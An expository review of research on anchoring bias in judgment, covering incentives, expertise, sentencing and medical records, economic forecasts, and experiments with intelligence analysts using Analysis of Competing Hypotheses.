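Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, offer a more specific reason why incentives often fail. They imagine someone who sees the number 500,000 and then guesses that a buffalo has 520,000 hairs. If offered money for accuracy, this person may worry that they adjusted too far or in the wrong direction, and may move back toward 500,000. Someone who had seen the number 10 would know that the answer was much higher, so trying harder would take them further from the anchor.

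Their experiments supported this explanation. People who knew which way to adjust were more likely to think they hadn't adjusted far enough. Motivating people to be accurate moved their estimates further from the anchor when they were certain which way to adjust, but not when they were uncertain. This was true whether the experimenter supplied the anchor or people thought of it themselves.

The explanation fits the results from Nairobi, since many of the students probably couldn't tell whether the answer was above or below their anchor. It also suggests when high stakes might help an officer. If a machine gives a score of 90 to an aircraft that the officer has good reason to think is an airliner, the officer knows the score is too high, and a strong wish to be right should lead to a larger correction. If the score is 70 and the radar picture is ambiguous, the officer may not know which way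 to correct it, and these are the cases in which an officer most needs the machine's help.

Evidence is mixed on whether people anchor less when they know which direction to adjust from the anchor. The pooled analysis linked this knowledge to the size of the anchoring effect, but the metastudy found that it had little or no effect. Simmons and colleagues mainly claim that incentives work better when people know the direction, and neither result directly contradicts this. Testing the claim requires an experiment that varies both incentives and knowledge of the direction.

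Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, explain that to correct a biased judgment, people have to know that it is biased, want to correct it, know the direction and size of the bias, and have enough control over their answer to do so. Payment gives them only the motivation. Wilson and colleagues also found that anchoring was hard to avoid even for people warned about it.

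Payment doesn't reduce anchoring, although the metastudy found that distraction increases it. These results may not need reconciling, because replications by Röseler and colleagues found no effect of distraction. If distraction does increase anchoring, one possible explanation is that people already think about as hard as is useful. Distraction would then reduce useful thought, and the extra thought prompted by payment wouldn't help.

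### What expertise consists of

An expert may know a lot about the quantity being judged, have spent many years in a profession, or have practiced a judgment many times with quick feedback. These often go together, but they may affect anchoring differently.

The best evidence that expertise reduces anchoring concerns knowledge of the quantity being estimated. In one experiment, Wilson and colleagues had 116 students draw a supposedly random number, which was always 1,930 for those who received an anchor. Some compared it with the number of countries in the United Nations, and others with the number of physicians in the local phone book. All the students then estimated the number of countries. They also rated their knowledge of the subject, and Wilson and colleagues report that knowledgeable people were less susceptible to anchors of this kind.

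This fits the account in *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*, because knowledge usually narrows the range of answers that seem plausible. Someone who is sure that the United Nations has between 180 and 200 members can't move far toward 1,930 without giving an answer they know is wrong.

People who already know more may also be better at estimating in general, so the strongest evidence that expertise reduces anchoring comes from the two preregistered experiments in *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, in which the researchers created the differences in expertise themselves. However, the participants gained expertise in the same visual task they were tested on, and few professionals have training that matches their judgments so closely.

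Knowledge may also help only if it concerns the numbers. An officer might accurately rank ten aircraft from most to least dangerous but not know whether the most dangerous one should get a 60 or a 90. A high anchor could then raise all ten ratings without changing their order. Experience with the rating scale might prevent this in a way that experience with aircraft would not.

Years in a profession don't guarantee this kind of knowledge. A physician with 20 years' experience may have seen very few cases like the one in the experiment, or may never have had to express a diagnosis as a percentage. Liaw and colleagues found no significant difference in anchoring by level of medical training.

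Practice with rapid feedback should be more useful, because it shows people how wrong they tend to be and in which direction. Car salespeople, who negotiate far more often than mechanics, were the ones who reacted against overly precise prices, but this shows only that they had learned to distrust some sellers. None of these experiments compared the same practice with and without feedback, so they can't show how much the feedback contributes.

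Many professionals also get little feedback, or feedback that the anchor has influenced. A judge never learns what the correct sentence was. An estate agent learns what a house sold for, but the list price may have influenced the buyer too, so the sale price can make the agent's reliance on the list price look justified. Air-defense officers may serve for years without encountering a hostile aircraft, so they may learn a lot about false alarms but almost nothing about missed attacks.

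### Why professional experience often makes no visible difference

*Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* notes that some earlier studies found weaker anchoring in experts than in novices, while others found similar or stronger anchoring. These results are easier to reconcile if expertise helps only when it narrows the range of plausible answers. Training for a visual task can narrow that range because the task has a correct answer, but judicial experience may not, since even experienced judges disagree widely about the same case.

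The studies of professionals were also too small to reliably detect even a large difference between experts and novices. Suppose that novices show an anchoring effect of 0.8 and that expertise halves it to 0.4. Researchers would need about 50 people, half with a high anchor and half with a low one, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the novices' anchoring. They would need nearly 800 for the same chance of detecting that experts anchor less, because they would be comparing two differences, each with its own error. Liaw and colleagues had 124 participants, and the experiment on mood by Englich and Soder had 163. Professionals may therefore anchor only half as much as novices even when studies of this size find no significant difference.

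Most of these studies found substantial anchoring among professionals, regardless of how they compared with novices. It would be wrong to conclude from this research that professionals probably anchor less. Even a judge who anchors half as much as a student could give a defendant several extra months in prison because of an irrelevant number.

Confidence does not reliably show that someone will resist an anchor. The junior lawyers in Englich and Soder's experiment were more confident than the students but did not anchor less overall. In the metastudy, people who thought they knew more did anchor less. These results may be compatible because people can often tell whether they have learned a particular fact, such as the length of a river, whereas a lawyer's confidence in a sentencing decision may come from training and status. An officer's confidence is likewise more informative when it comes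 from seeing many similar tracks and learning what they turned out to be than when it comes from rank.

### Personal responsibility, fear and danger

A month's income is a large reward, but the students in Nairobi could only gain money, and no one else suffered if they were wrong. A commander's mistake could lead to shooting down an airliner or losing a ship.

There is little evidence on whether personal responsibility reduces anchoring. In the closest test among the experiments on professionals, Brewer and colleagues told some physicians that a patient advocacy group would review their answers, and this made no difference. However, the physicians were judging an invented patient and faced no punishment. Real responsibility could make a commander examine a machine's score more carefully. It could also make following the score more attractive, because a commander who follows it can later cite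 the machine's score, while one who overrules it has to defend a personal judgment.

Research on emotion has not filled the gap. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* cites studies of anchoring in people who are sad, angry or disgusted, but none of their titles mentions fear or danger. The nearest evidence on emotion in professionals is Englich and Soder's study of happy and sad lawyers, but writing about a sad event is very different from believing that a missile is on its way.

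Fear might motivate people to be accurate, but that seems to do little to reduce anchoring unless they know which way to adjust. It might also distract them, which would increase anchoring if the metastudy is right. Enke and colleagues cite experiments on "choking under pressure", in which researchers offered very large rewards for tasks involving creativity, memory and physical skill. The students in their own study did not anchor more when the bonus was large, but losing a bonus is less frightening than being attacked.

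Danger also changes how much each kind of mistake matters. Enke and colleagues paid students for accuracy, so an estimate 10 points too high cost a student as much as one 10 points too low. A commander may consider letting an attacker through three times as bad as firing on an innocent aircraft. If there is no time to gather more evidence, it then makes sense to fire when the probability of an attack is above 25 percent. If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 percent.

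A frightened commander might therefore fire more readily without anchoring any more or less than a calm one. But the threshold for firing can also determine whether anchoring changes the decision. If a machine's score raises the commander's estimate from 20 to 30 percent, the decision changes at a threshold of 25 percent but not at 50. To separate danger's effect on anchoring from its effect on the threshold, an experiment would have to vary both the score and the consequences of each mistake, and record the commander's estimate as well as the decision to fire.

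## Anchoring in records of real sentences, diagnoses and forecasts

Court files, medical records and published forecasts come from real decisions, so studies that use them avoid the doubts about invented cases. But in these records, unlike in experiments, an anchor and a decision may agree because both reflect the same facts.

A prosecutor's demand can predict a judge's sentence even if the judge never anchors on it. Suppose a prosecutor demands 15 months for every 10 months a crime deserves, and the judge ignores the demand and imposes exactly what the crime deserves. The demand would still predict the sentence perfectly, with each extra month demanded going with two-thirds of a month more in the sentence. A log of threat scores and officers' ratings would be just as hard to interpret, because a fast aircraft heading for the ship raises both numbers.

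A confounder is a fact that influences both the anchor and the decision. Researchers can adjust for recorded confounders, for example by comparing only defendants convicted of the same crime. But a prosecutor reads the whole file, and a database usually holds only part of it, so some confounders may be missing from the data. The expected decision can also influence the anchor, since a prosecutor who expects a lenient sentence may ask for less.

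### Prosecutors' demands in court files

Englich cites two analyses of real court files, one by Martin and Alonso (1997) in Spain and one by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2005) in Germany. In both, judges appeared to give the prosecution's request a lot of weight. *Anchoring Effect of the Prosecutor's Demand on Sentence* (Kim and Chae, 2017) reports that the Spanish analysis found a link between the request and the sentence for rape but no significant link for attempted rape. Neither analysis can separate the effect of anchoring from the effect of the crime's seriousness.

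Some researchers count how often the decision matches the anchor. *Study of the effects of anchorage in judicial judgements in child custody* classed 70.2 percent of 811 Spanish custody rulings as anchored. The anchor was the original claim or, on appeal, the earlier court's decision. A ruling can count as anchored under this measure even if the judge granted the claim because it was well founded.

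*Sentencing recommendations, anchoring effect and fairness in criminal justice* (Lin and Ma, 2018) analyzed 520 criminal sentences in China. Prosecutors' recommendations were closely linked to prison terms, fines and periods of probation. The link was weaker when the defendant had a lawyer, when the court changed the charge, and when circumstances relevant to the sentence changed at trial. This pattern does not show that judges were anchoring in the other cases. For example, the link should weaken after a change of charge even if judges never anchor, because a recommendation for robbery is a poor guide to the right sentence for theft.

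*Bindingness or Determinacy*, a much larger Chinese study by Lin and Li, covers 32,916 drunk-driving judgments. A 2018 law told courts that they should generally adopt the prosecutor's recommendation when a defendant admits guilt. Courts adopted a very high proportion of recommendations both before and after the law, so the law doesn't seem to explain the high rate. Exact recommendations affected sentences differently from ranges, which Lin and Li take as a sign that an exact figure works as an anchor. They also suggest that prosecutors and judges had gradually come to agree on the usual sentence for drunk driving. If prosecutors give exact figures mainly when they know what the judge will impose, those figures will match the sentence without influencing it.

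Kim and Chae give the clearest numbers, from 2,733 sentences for sex crimes in Korea. Prosecutors demanded 59.4 months on average and judges imposed 36.3. Judges exceeded the demand in only 131 cases. After Kim and Chae adjusted for 22 recorded factors, such as premeditation and confession, each extra month in the demand was associated with an extra 0.31 months in the sentence. The figure rose to 0.46 when they also adjusted for the type of crime, so the estimate depends a good deal on which factors the analysis includes.

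They also found that each extra month the prosecutor demanded went with an extra 0.25 months in the sentence at the 10th percentile of sentences and 0.78 months at the 90th. They conclude that judges rely more on prosecutors in serious cases because a mistake there weighs on them more heavily. But their method ranks each sentence against others with the same demand and the same recorded factors, so the 0.78 describes sentences that were harsh for the demand, not necessarily sentences for the most serious crimes. The same pattern would appear if lenient judges imposed a quarter of whatever the prosecutor asked for and harsh judges imposed three-quarters.

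Kim and Chae acknowledge that judges may influence prosecutors, rather than the other way around. Like Imhoff and Nickolaus, they think judges can reasonably take a prosecutor's professional opinion into account.

Courts that assign prosecutors to cases at random could provide better evidence. If judges gave longer sentences when the prosecutor was one who tends to request them, differences between the crimes could not explain it. But those prosecutors might also argue their cases more forcefully, so anchoring might not be the cause.

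### A murder sentence and the next defendant

*Judicial Scarring* (Srinivasan, 2023) avoided much of the confounding problem by studying the sentence the same judge had just given someone else for murder, which carries no information about the current defendant. In Cook County, Illinois, the minimum sentence for first-degree murder is 20 years in prison, while the average sentence for other felonies is 756 days, counting probation as zero.

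The data cover 117,915 sentences by 56 judges between 2011 and 2022. For each murder sentencing, Srinivasan compared the judge's other sentences in the 100 days before and after with those of judges in the same courthouse who sentenced no murderer in that period. The judge also had to have gone 100 days without sentencing another one. A statistical model first predicted each sentence from the defendant's age, sex, race and class of felony, as well as from the judge, the courthouse and the period. The analysis then used the difference between the actual and predicted sentences. Economists call this design difference-in-differences:

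Effect = (murder judge after − murder judge before) − (other judges after − other judges before)

The subtraction removes anything constant about the judge, such as general harshness, and anything that affects the whole courthouse at once, such as a rise in violent crime. The remaining difference is an effect of the murder case, provided that the two sets of sentences would otherwise have moved in parallel. In the 100 days before the murder sentencing, they differed in length by less than 5 days on average.

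In the 10 days afterward, the murder judges' sentences were 97 days longer, or 13 percent of the average. They were still 37 days longer over the following 90 days, but this estimate is less certain because other things could have changed in that time.

The Cook County judges gave longer sentences for ordinary crimes after a murder case. An earlier laboratory experiment by Pepitone and DiNubile found an effect in the opposite direction, as would happen if a burglary seemed mild by contrast with a murder.

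Judges might also have postponed their worst cases until after a murder sentencing. The share of serious felonies was 2 percentage points higher in the 10 days afterward. The analysis adjusts for the class of felony, but the postponed cases could have been worse in ways the data do not record. Srinivasan can't rule this out, but notes that judges and lawyers usually agree on hearing dates weeks or months ahead. The calculation also treats sentences as statistically independent, so the estimate is less precise than it looks if a judge's sentences in the same fortnight tend to rise and fall together for other reasons.

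Srinivasan calls the effect "anchoring-like" because a murder case involves more than a large number. The judge may have seen disturbing evidence, become angry or afraid, or come to think that violent crime is more common. The effect was 186 days larger for defendants of the same race as the murderer. A number alone can't explain that difference, since 40 years is the same anchor whatever the next defendant's race. The difference suggests that some defendants reminded the judge of the murderer. Most people convicted of murder in the county are Black, and the effect was 131 days larger for Black defendants than for others.

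The study is therefore better evidence that something irrelevant lengthened sentences than that the cause was anchoring on a number.

### A diagnosis in the triage note

Heart failure and pulmonary embolism can both cause shortness of breath, so a physician who settles on heart failure too early may miss an embolism. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) looked for this error in 108,019 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments by patients with known heart failure who arrived short of breath.

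Before the physician saw a patient, a triage nurse (who makes the initial assessment) wrote down the reason for the visit. In 4.1 percent of visits the note mentioned heart failure. Ly and colleagues compared these with the other visits, adjusting for risk factors for clots, the severity of the heart failure and the individual physician:

| | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
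| Tested for pulmonary embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Given a blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Physicians who read a note mentioning heart failure tested about a third fewer patients for an embolism and took 15.5 minutes longer when they did test.

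The patients for whom nurses mentioned heart failure had been ill for longer and had fewer signs of a clot than the others, so physicians had some reason to test them less. Adjusting for the recorded differences reduced the gap in testing only from 5.2 to 4.6 percentage points, but the records lacked other relevant facts, such as whether the patient was coughing up blood.

The last row of the table is the best argument that the lower rate of testing was a mistake. If the notes had identified patients at lower risk, fewer of those patients should have turned out to have an embolism, but the two groups had almost the same rate. The estimate is not very precise, and the risk among patients whose note mentioned heart failure could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth lower to a third higher. Even a risk a fifth lower would probably not justify a third fewer tests. Physicians may also have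 missed some embolisms in the group they tested less, in which case its true risk was higher than the records suggest.

The difference in diagnoses during the visit is weaker evidence. Only about 4,400 notes mentioned heart failure, and physicians diagnosed an embolism during about two of those visits, compared with the ten or eleven expected from the rate among other patients.

Ly and colleagues also raise the possibility that physicians responded to what the patient said rather than to the note. A patient who tells the nurse that their heart failure is getting worse will probably tell the physician the same thing. Either way, an early suggestion may have kept the physician from considering a clot, but changing the form would help only if the note was responsible. Researchers could test this by having nurses at some hospitals record symptoms but not diagnoses. Patients would still say the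 same things to the physician, so if testing rose only at those hospitals, that would suggest the note had influenced physicians.

The study is valuable because the anchor was a label, as in the experiment on managers' classification of weaknesses, and because it recorded what physicians did. In the mailed case about a possible embolism, an arbitrary percentage changed physicians' estimates but had no detectable effect on treatment.

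### Forecasts that stay close to last month's figure

Economic forecasters should be well placed to avoid anchoring, because they make the same kind of prediction every month and soon learn the correct answer. Researchers can also compare each forecast with what happened, a test that court files don't allow.

Campbell and Sharpe (2009), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, studied the average forecasts in a survey of professionals from the early 1990s to 2006. The forecasts covered ten series of American data, such as retail sales and consumer confidence. Campbell and Sharpe suppose that a published forecast mixes the best available prediction with a recent value, which is either last month's figure or the average of the last three:

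Forecast = λ × best prediction + (1 − λ) × recent value

If λ is 1, there is no anchoring. The best prediction already takes proper account of the recent value, so any extra weight on that value makes the forecast worse. Nobody can observe the best prediction directly, but rearranging the equation gives a relationship between things that researchers can observe:

Expected error = γ × (forecast − recent value)

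γ = (1 − λ) / λ

The error is the actual figure minus the forecast. Suppose an index stood at 100 last month and the best prediction for this month is 110. A forecaster who gives last month's figure a weight of 40 percent publishes 106. That forecast is 6 points above last month's figure, and on average the index will turn out 4 points above the forecast, so γ is 4/6, or about 0.67. A positive γ means that forecasts move in the right direction but not far enough.

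In the version of the test that fitted each series best, γ was significantly positive for eight of the ten series. It was 0.71 for consumer confidence, which implies that forecasters put a weight of about 40 percent on last month's figure, and 0.25 for retail sales, which implies a weight of about 20 percent. Bond yields reacted only to the part of each forecast error that the equation could not predict, which suggests that bond traders knew about the anchoring.

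Campbell and Sharpe warn that the pattern doesn't prove that forecasters are irrational. Depending on how clients reward them, forecasters may do better by staying close to what everyone already knows than by relying on their own information.

The pattern can also appear in an average when no individual forecast is biased. Suppose every forecaster knows last month's figure of 100 and has a private clue about this month's. Because the clues are noisy, each forecaster rightly gives the clue 60 percent of the weight and last month's figure 40 percent. If the clues average 110, the forecasts average 106. With enough forecasters, the noise in the clues cancels out and the true figure is close to 110, but the average forecast still gives last month's figure 40 percent of the weight. The test would then produce a γ of 0.67, as it would if everyone had anchored.

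Hess and Orbe (2013), in *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts?*, go further and call the bias "a statistical artifact". In an earlier working paper, they applied the test to 23 series and found a significant γ for 18, though it was negative for two of those. They then corrected each forecast for the apparent bias, using only data available at the time. If forecasters were anchoring, the correction should have made the forecasts more accurate. It significantly improved forecasts for only two series, consumer confidence and durable goods orders, and made forecasts for two others worse.

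This is good evidence that the bias is too small or too unstable to matter much for most series. Hess and Orbe's explanation for the significant results is less convincing. They point out that forecasters know more than the past values of a series, for example from other economic news, and argue that this extra knowledge raises γ. But if forecasters fully used what they knew, their errors would not be predictable from last month's figure and their own forecast. By Hess and Orbe's own formula, extra knowledge generally raises γ only if the outcome tends to move further than forecasters predicted from that knowledge. So the forecasts were still too cautious, and anchoring, incentives and averaging could each be the reason.

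In the same study, forecasters beat statistical models based on past values for all 23 series. This shows that forecasters have useful information, but they can still keep their forecasts too close to last month's figure.

More recent work has not settled the dispute. *Exceeding Expectations* (Birz, Dutta and Yu, 2015, revised 2019) again reports that past announcements predict the errors in survey forecasts, and attributes this to anchoring. It also finds that forecasts are too low on average. Anchoring on past values would produce low forecasts in a series that usually rises, but low forecasts are not in themselves a sign of anchoring. To separate anchoring from the effect of averaging, researchers would need to follow individual forecasters and test whether each one's errors are predictable.

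### How large the effects are

Putting the results on a common scale makes them easier to compare with experiments. In Cook County, the average sentence is about 6,500 days below the 20-year minimum for murder, so 97 days is at most 1.5 percent of the way to the anchor. For the emergency patients, the 4.6-percentage-point difference in testing is about 0.14 standard deviations.

| Record | Measure | Size | Result from experiments |
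|---|---|---|---|
| Korean sentences | Change in sentence per month demanded | 0.31 to 0.46 | 0.29 among German law students |
| Cook County sentences | Share of the distance to the anchor | 0.015 at most | 0.42 for lawyers who threw dice |
| Consumer confidence forecasts | Implied weight on last month's figure | About 0.4 | Mean anchoring index of 0.49 for general-knowledge questions |
| Tests for embolism | Difference in standard deviations | 0.14 | Average of 0.825 in the pooled analysis |

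The Korean estimate is close to the experimental one, but this may be a coincidence because the two measure different things. All the German students read the same file, so the experimental estimate of 0.29 is the effect of the demand alone. The Korean estimate also includes the effect of any confounder missing from the data.

The studies of judges after a murder and of physicians found the two smallest effects. This may be partly because they controlled better for confounding, but their anchors were also weaker. The murder sentence concerned another person and came days earlier, and such an extreme number usually moves people's judgments only a small fraction of the way toward it. The triage note was only a word or two, and physicians could also consult the symptoms, test results and medical history.

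Even a small effect on these scales can matter greatly to the person concerned. In Cook County, a shift of 1.5 percent of the distance to a murder sentence amounted to more than three months in prison. About 6 percent of defendants came before a judge who had sentenced a murderer in the previous 10 days.

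## Experiments with intelligence analysts and structured techniques

Intelligence analysts usually begin a threat assessment with the last report, which gives a threat level and the reasons for it, and update it with new information. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a CIA text on errors in analysis, describes a previous analysis of the same subject as a natural starting point for an estimate. *Influences on threat assessment in a military context* (Bang and Liwång, 2016) reports that working rules in a military intelligence organization can require analysts to start from recent assessments of the same area or threat.

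Keeping the old level is also easier than changing it. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* examines the official standards for American analysts, which include one on the consistency of analytic judgments. An analyst who changes the level has to justify the change to readers who remember the last report, but may face few questions for leaving it alone.

An earlier assessment is an informative anchor and often deserves a lot of weight, but analysts who rely on it may respond too slowly to change. Suppose a threat falls from 80 to 40 on a 100-point scale and stays there, and each month's analyst gives the previous report 70 percent of the weight and the new evidence 30 percent. The ratings in the next three reports will be 68, 60 and 54. Someone who reads all three may think that three analysts independently found a moderate threat, although each mostly repeated the previous rating.

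### Reluctance to lower a threat level

Bang and Liwång tested how earlier assessments affect officers' threat assessments, in an experiment described in Swedish Defense University's *The intelligence services' assessments are influenced by the organizational culture* (2017). Participants assessed the threat to Swedish units in Afghanistan. One group received no earlier assessments, a second received some material from them, and a third received more.

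The group that worked alone departed furthest from the earlier assessments, while the other two stayed very close to them. This would happen even if everyone were perfectly rational, because only those two groups knew what the earlier analysts had concluded. The difference doesn't show which group was closest to the truth.

Officers who had seen an earlier assessment were reluctant to lower the threat level, and most recommended raising it. Anchoring alone can't explain this, because it should discourage raising a rating as much as lowering it. Bang suggests that the officers were being cautious. The new information may also have justified some of the increases.

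Caution is reasonable when a commander decides how well to protect a base, but it causes problems when an analyst builds it into the threat estimate. The commander may add a safety margin without knowing that the analyst already has. The next analyst then starts from the higher estimate and may raise it again, so the official threat level could rise for months while the actual threat stays the same.

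*Hur Tungt Väger Ankaret* (Teixeira Weidenholm and Lindquist, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Lund University, found a similar asymmetry. In its experiment, 85 people rated the severity of fictional threats to Sweden, and some scenarios came with an analyst's rating. High ratings from the analyst had a significant effect on participants' own ratings, but low ones did not. Teixeira Weidenholm and Lindquist suggest that people would rather overestimate a danger than underestimate it. Alternatively, the low ratings may have been closer to what participants would have said anyway, which would have left less room for an effect.

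### First hypotheses and first reports

Analysts can also anchor on their own first impression. In *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989) gave US Army intelligence analysts a realistic battlefield scenario. Working in pairs, the analysts chose the most likely of three routes for an enemy attack and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three batches of 15 reports and updated their answer after each batch. In every batch, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral.

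Pairs of analysts read the same reports, and their confidence tended to rise whichever route they had initially chosen. Some increase was justified because no report supported the third route, so its probability should have fallen. But the analysts also gave more weight to reports that supported their choice than to reports that contradicted it. Although they usually recognized when a report contradicted their choice, they often rated it as neutral and sometimes dismissed it as enemy deception.

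Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits a current belief or to give such evidence too much weight. Doubting a surprising report is sometimes reasonable, since a report that conflicts with strong evidence is more likely to be false. But the analysts' first choice rested on little more than the opening scenario. If they discounted reports because of that choice, and then became more confident because so little evidence seemed to contradict it, their reasoning was circular.

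Tolcott described follow-up experiments in a paper in Collyer's *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium* (1992). A short briefing on biases reduced the problem, as did displays that showed how uncertain the positions of enemy units were. Analysts also paid more attention to contradictory evidence when they could choose which information to request.

Wickens, Ketels and colleagues (2010) examined the effect of report order more directly in *The Anchoring Heuristic in Intelligence Integration*. In a simulation of intelligence gathering, participants received seven cues about an enemy threat, one after another, and combined them into a judgment. In the first experiment, participants gave too much weight to the earliest cues.

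This primacy effect is especially harmful when the situation is changing, because the earliest cues are the most likely to be out of date. Suppose each cue is worth 80 percent as much as the one after it. The latest of seven cues should then get about 25 percent of the weight and the first less than 7 percent. An analyst who weighted all seven equally would rely too much on old information, and one who favored the first few would rely on it even more.

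In the second experiment, Wickens and colleagues added a sentence or so to the instructions to emphasize the age of the information. Participants then weighted the most recent cues more appropriately, but they still anchored on the early ones. The instruction may have helped because, as in the experiments by Simmons and colleagues, people knew which way to correct their judgment. Air-defense officers face this problem at a faster pace, with new radar reports arriving every few seconds.

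### How Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works

Intelligence agencies have tried to prevent such errors with structured analytic techniques, written procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) explain in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* that these techniques were mostly optional until the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons. A 2004 law then required American agencies to use them.

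One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer set out in a 1999 book for analysts. It has eight steps:

1. List all the hypotheses. They should exclude one another and, if possible, cover every explanation.
2. List the important evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Rate every item against every hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
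4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings for each hypothesis and ignore the positive ones. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few crucial items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusion.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine it.

In the following invented example, an analyst wants to know why a foreign brigade has moved to the border:

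| Evidence | Attack | Exercise | Routine rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brigade has moved to the border | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It has brought field hospitals | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| It has stopped using its radios | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| It has brought large stocks of live ammunition | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| The army has not called up reservists | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of negative ratings | −2 | −1 | −4 |

The analyst deletes the first row because the move fits all three hypotheses equally well. The analyst rejects a routine rotation and reports an exercise as the most likely explanation, because it has the least evidence against it. In the sixth step, the analyst finds that this conclusion depends on the report about reservists. If that report is wrong, nothing counts against an attack, and attack becomes the leading hypothesis. The analyst then knows which report to check and what to watch for.

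Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) could reduce anchoring because it makes the analyst consider every hypothesis. For example, an analyst who has just read last month's report predicting a military exercise still has to ask how well the presence of field hospitals fits an attack.

But the fifth step is hard to defend. Three of the four remaining items strongly support an attack, and the analyst ignores all of them. If each point on the scale stood for the same change in how probable the evidence is, Bayes' rule would count positive and negative ratings alike. Attack would then score 4 and exercise 0. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the step comes from a misunderstanding of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a universal claim, such as "all swans are white", but never prove it. The analyst is judging claims about one brigade, which a single report seldom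 refutes.

ACH also has no step for considering base rates, meaning how common each explanation is in general. Armies hold exercises far more often than they attack, which could be a good reason to prefer the exercise hypothesis.

### Does it reduce anchoring?

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) at MITRE, a research corporation that works for the US government. The 24 participants were MITRE employees interested in intelligence analysis, and 12 had worked as intelligence analysts, for a median of 9.5 years.

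Participants had to explain an explosion that killed sailors on the battleship USS *Iowa* in 1989. The Navy had considered three causes: a crewman rammed the powder bags into the gun too hard, friction produced a spark, or the gun captain planted a device. The real cause remains uncertain, so Cheikes and colleagues could choose evidence to suit the experiment. Participants read 60 items in four rounds. The first two rounds favored ramming and sabotage, and the last two contained more evidence against those causes. By the end, the researchers considered friction the most likely cause. After each round, participants divided 100 points among the three causes.

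Average confidence in friction rose from 22.9 points after the first round to 31.6 after the last among the 12 people who used ACH, and fell from 30.2 to 28.5 among the 12 who didn't. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and both groups still favored ramming at the end.

Cheikes and colleagues regard this as only weak evidence of anchoring, because participants did not always agree with them about the strength of the evidence. The experiment also had no group that read the later evidence first, so it is impossible to tell whether people stuck with ramming because they had read the evidence for it early or because they found it convincing.

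The test of confirmation bias gave clearer results. Cheikes and colleagues measured how strongly people's confidence in a cause was correlated with how favorably they rated the next round's evidence for it:

| Participants | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Former or current intelligence analysts | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |
| No experience as an analyst | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |

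ACH seemed to greatly reduce the bias in people without professional experience but not in analysts. One reason is that the analysts were less biased to begin with, so ACH had less to correct, as Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*.

The benefit for inexperienced people is less certain than it looks. The figure of 0.77 comes from five people, and the significance test treated each person's nine pairs of ratings as separate observations. The two groups also rated the evidence at different times, since people who used ACH rated each item as they read it and the others rated everything at the end. The correlation can also arise without bias. For example, an engineer who knows how easily static electricity ignites powder may start out more confident that friction was the cause and also have good reason to find the later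 evidence for it stronger.

Participants rarely misjudged whether evidence supported or contradicted a cause. Of 984 ratings of evidence that the researchers thought did one or the other, only 14 went in the opposite direction. Like the army analysts, participants mostly understood the evidence against the cause they favored but gave it too little weight. Analysts can make the same mistake in an ACH matrix by entering −1 where −2 would be fair.

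Whitesmith tested ACH on material much closer to real intelligence work. According to a chapter summary on ScienceGate, participants assessed a disguised version of the case that Saddam Hussein had biological and nuclear weapons, which the United States used to support its decision to invade Iraq. The version of ACH taught to British analysts in 2016 and 2017 had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on order effects, such as the primacy effect that Wickens and colleagues found.

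In *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, Whitesmith pooled studies of order effects and found no compelling evidence that intelligence analysis is more or less prone to them than other work. Accountability, the amount of information and the need to rely on memory probably all influence them. If so, an agency might reduce order effects more by keeping all the reports in front of the analyst than by changing how the analyst scores the reports.

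### Does it make analysts more accurate?

Mandel, Dhami and their colleagues measured accuracy, because an analyst free of confirmation bias could still reach the wrong answer. They gave a problem to 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average, and reported the results in their 2018 and 2019 papers. Half of the analysts had just taken a half-day course on ACH and were required to use it, while the others could work however they liked.

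The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities were 46 percent for Conda, 31 percent for Dengo, 15 percent for Bango and 8 percent for Acanda.

| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
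| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Correlation between ratings of each fact's usefulness and its actual usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

The difference in average error was not significant and gives no sign that ACH helped. Random numbers would have produced an error of 33 points. ACH did make analysts much better at recognizing which facts were useful, but those who recognized them were no more accurate.

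Neglect of base rates probably explains much of this. If the tribes had been equally large, the 12 facts would have made Acanda the most likely tribe, at 36 percent, with Conda at 33 percent. An analyst who weighed the facts perfectly but ignored the tribes' sizes would therefore have chosen Acanda, which was actually the least likely.

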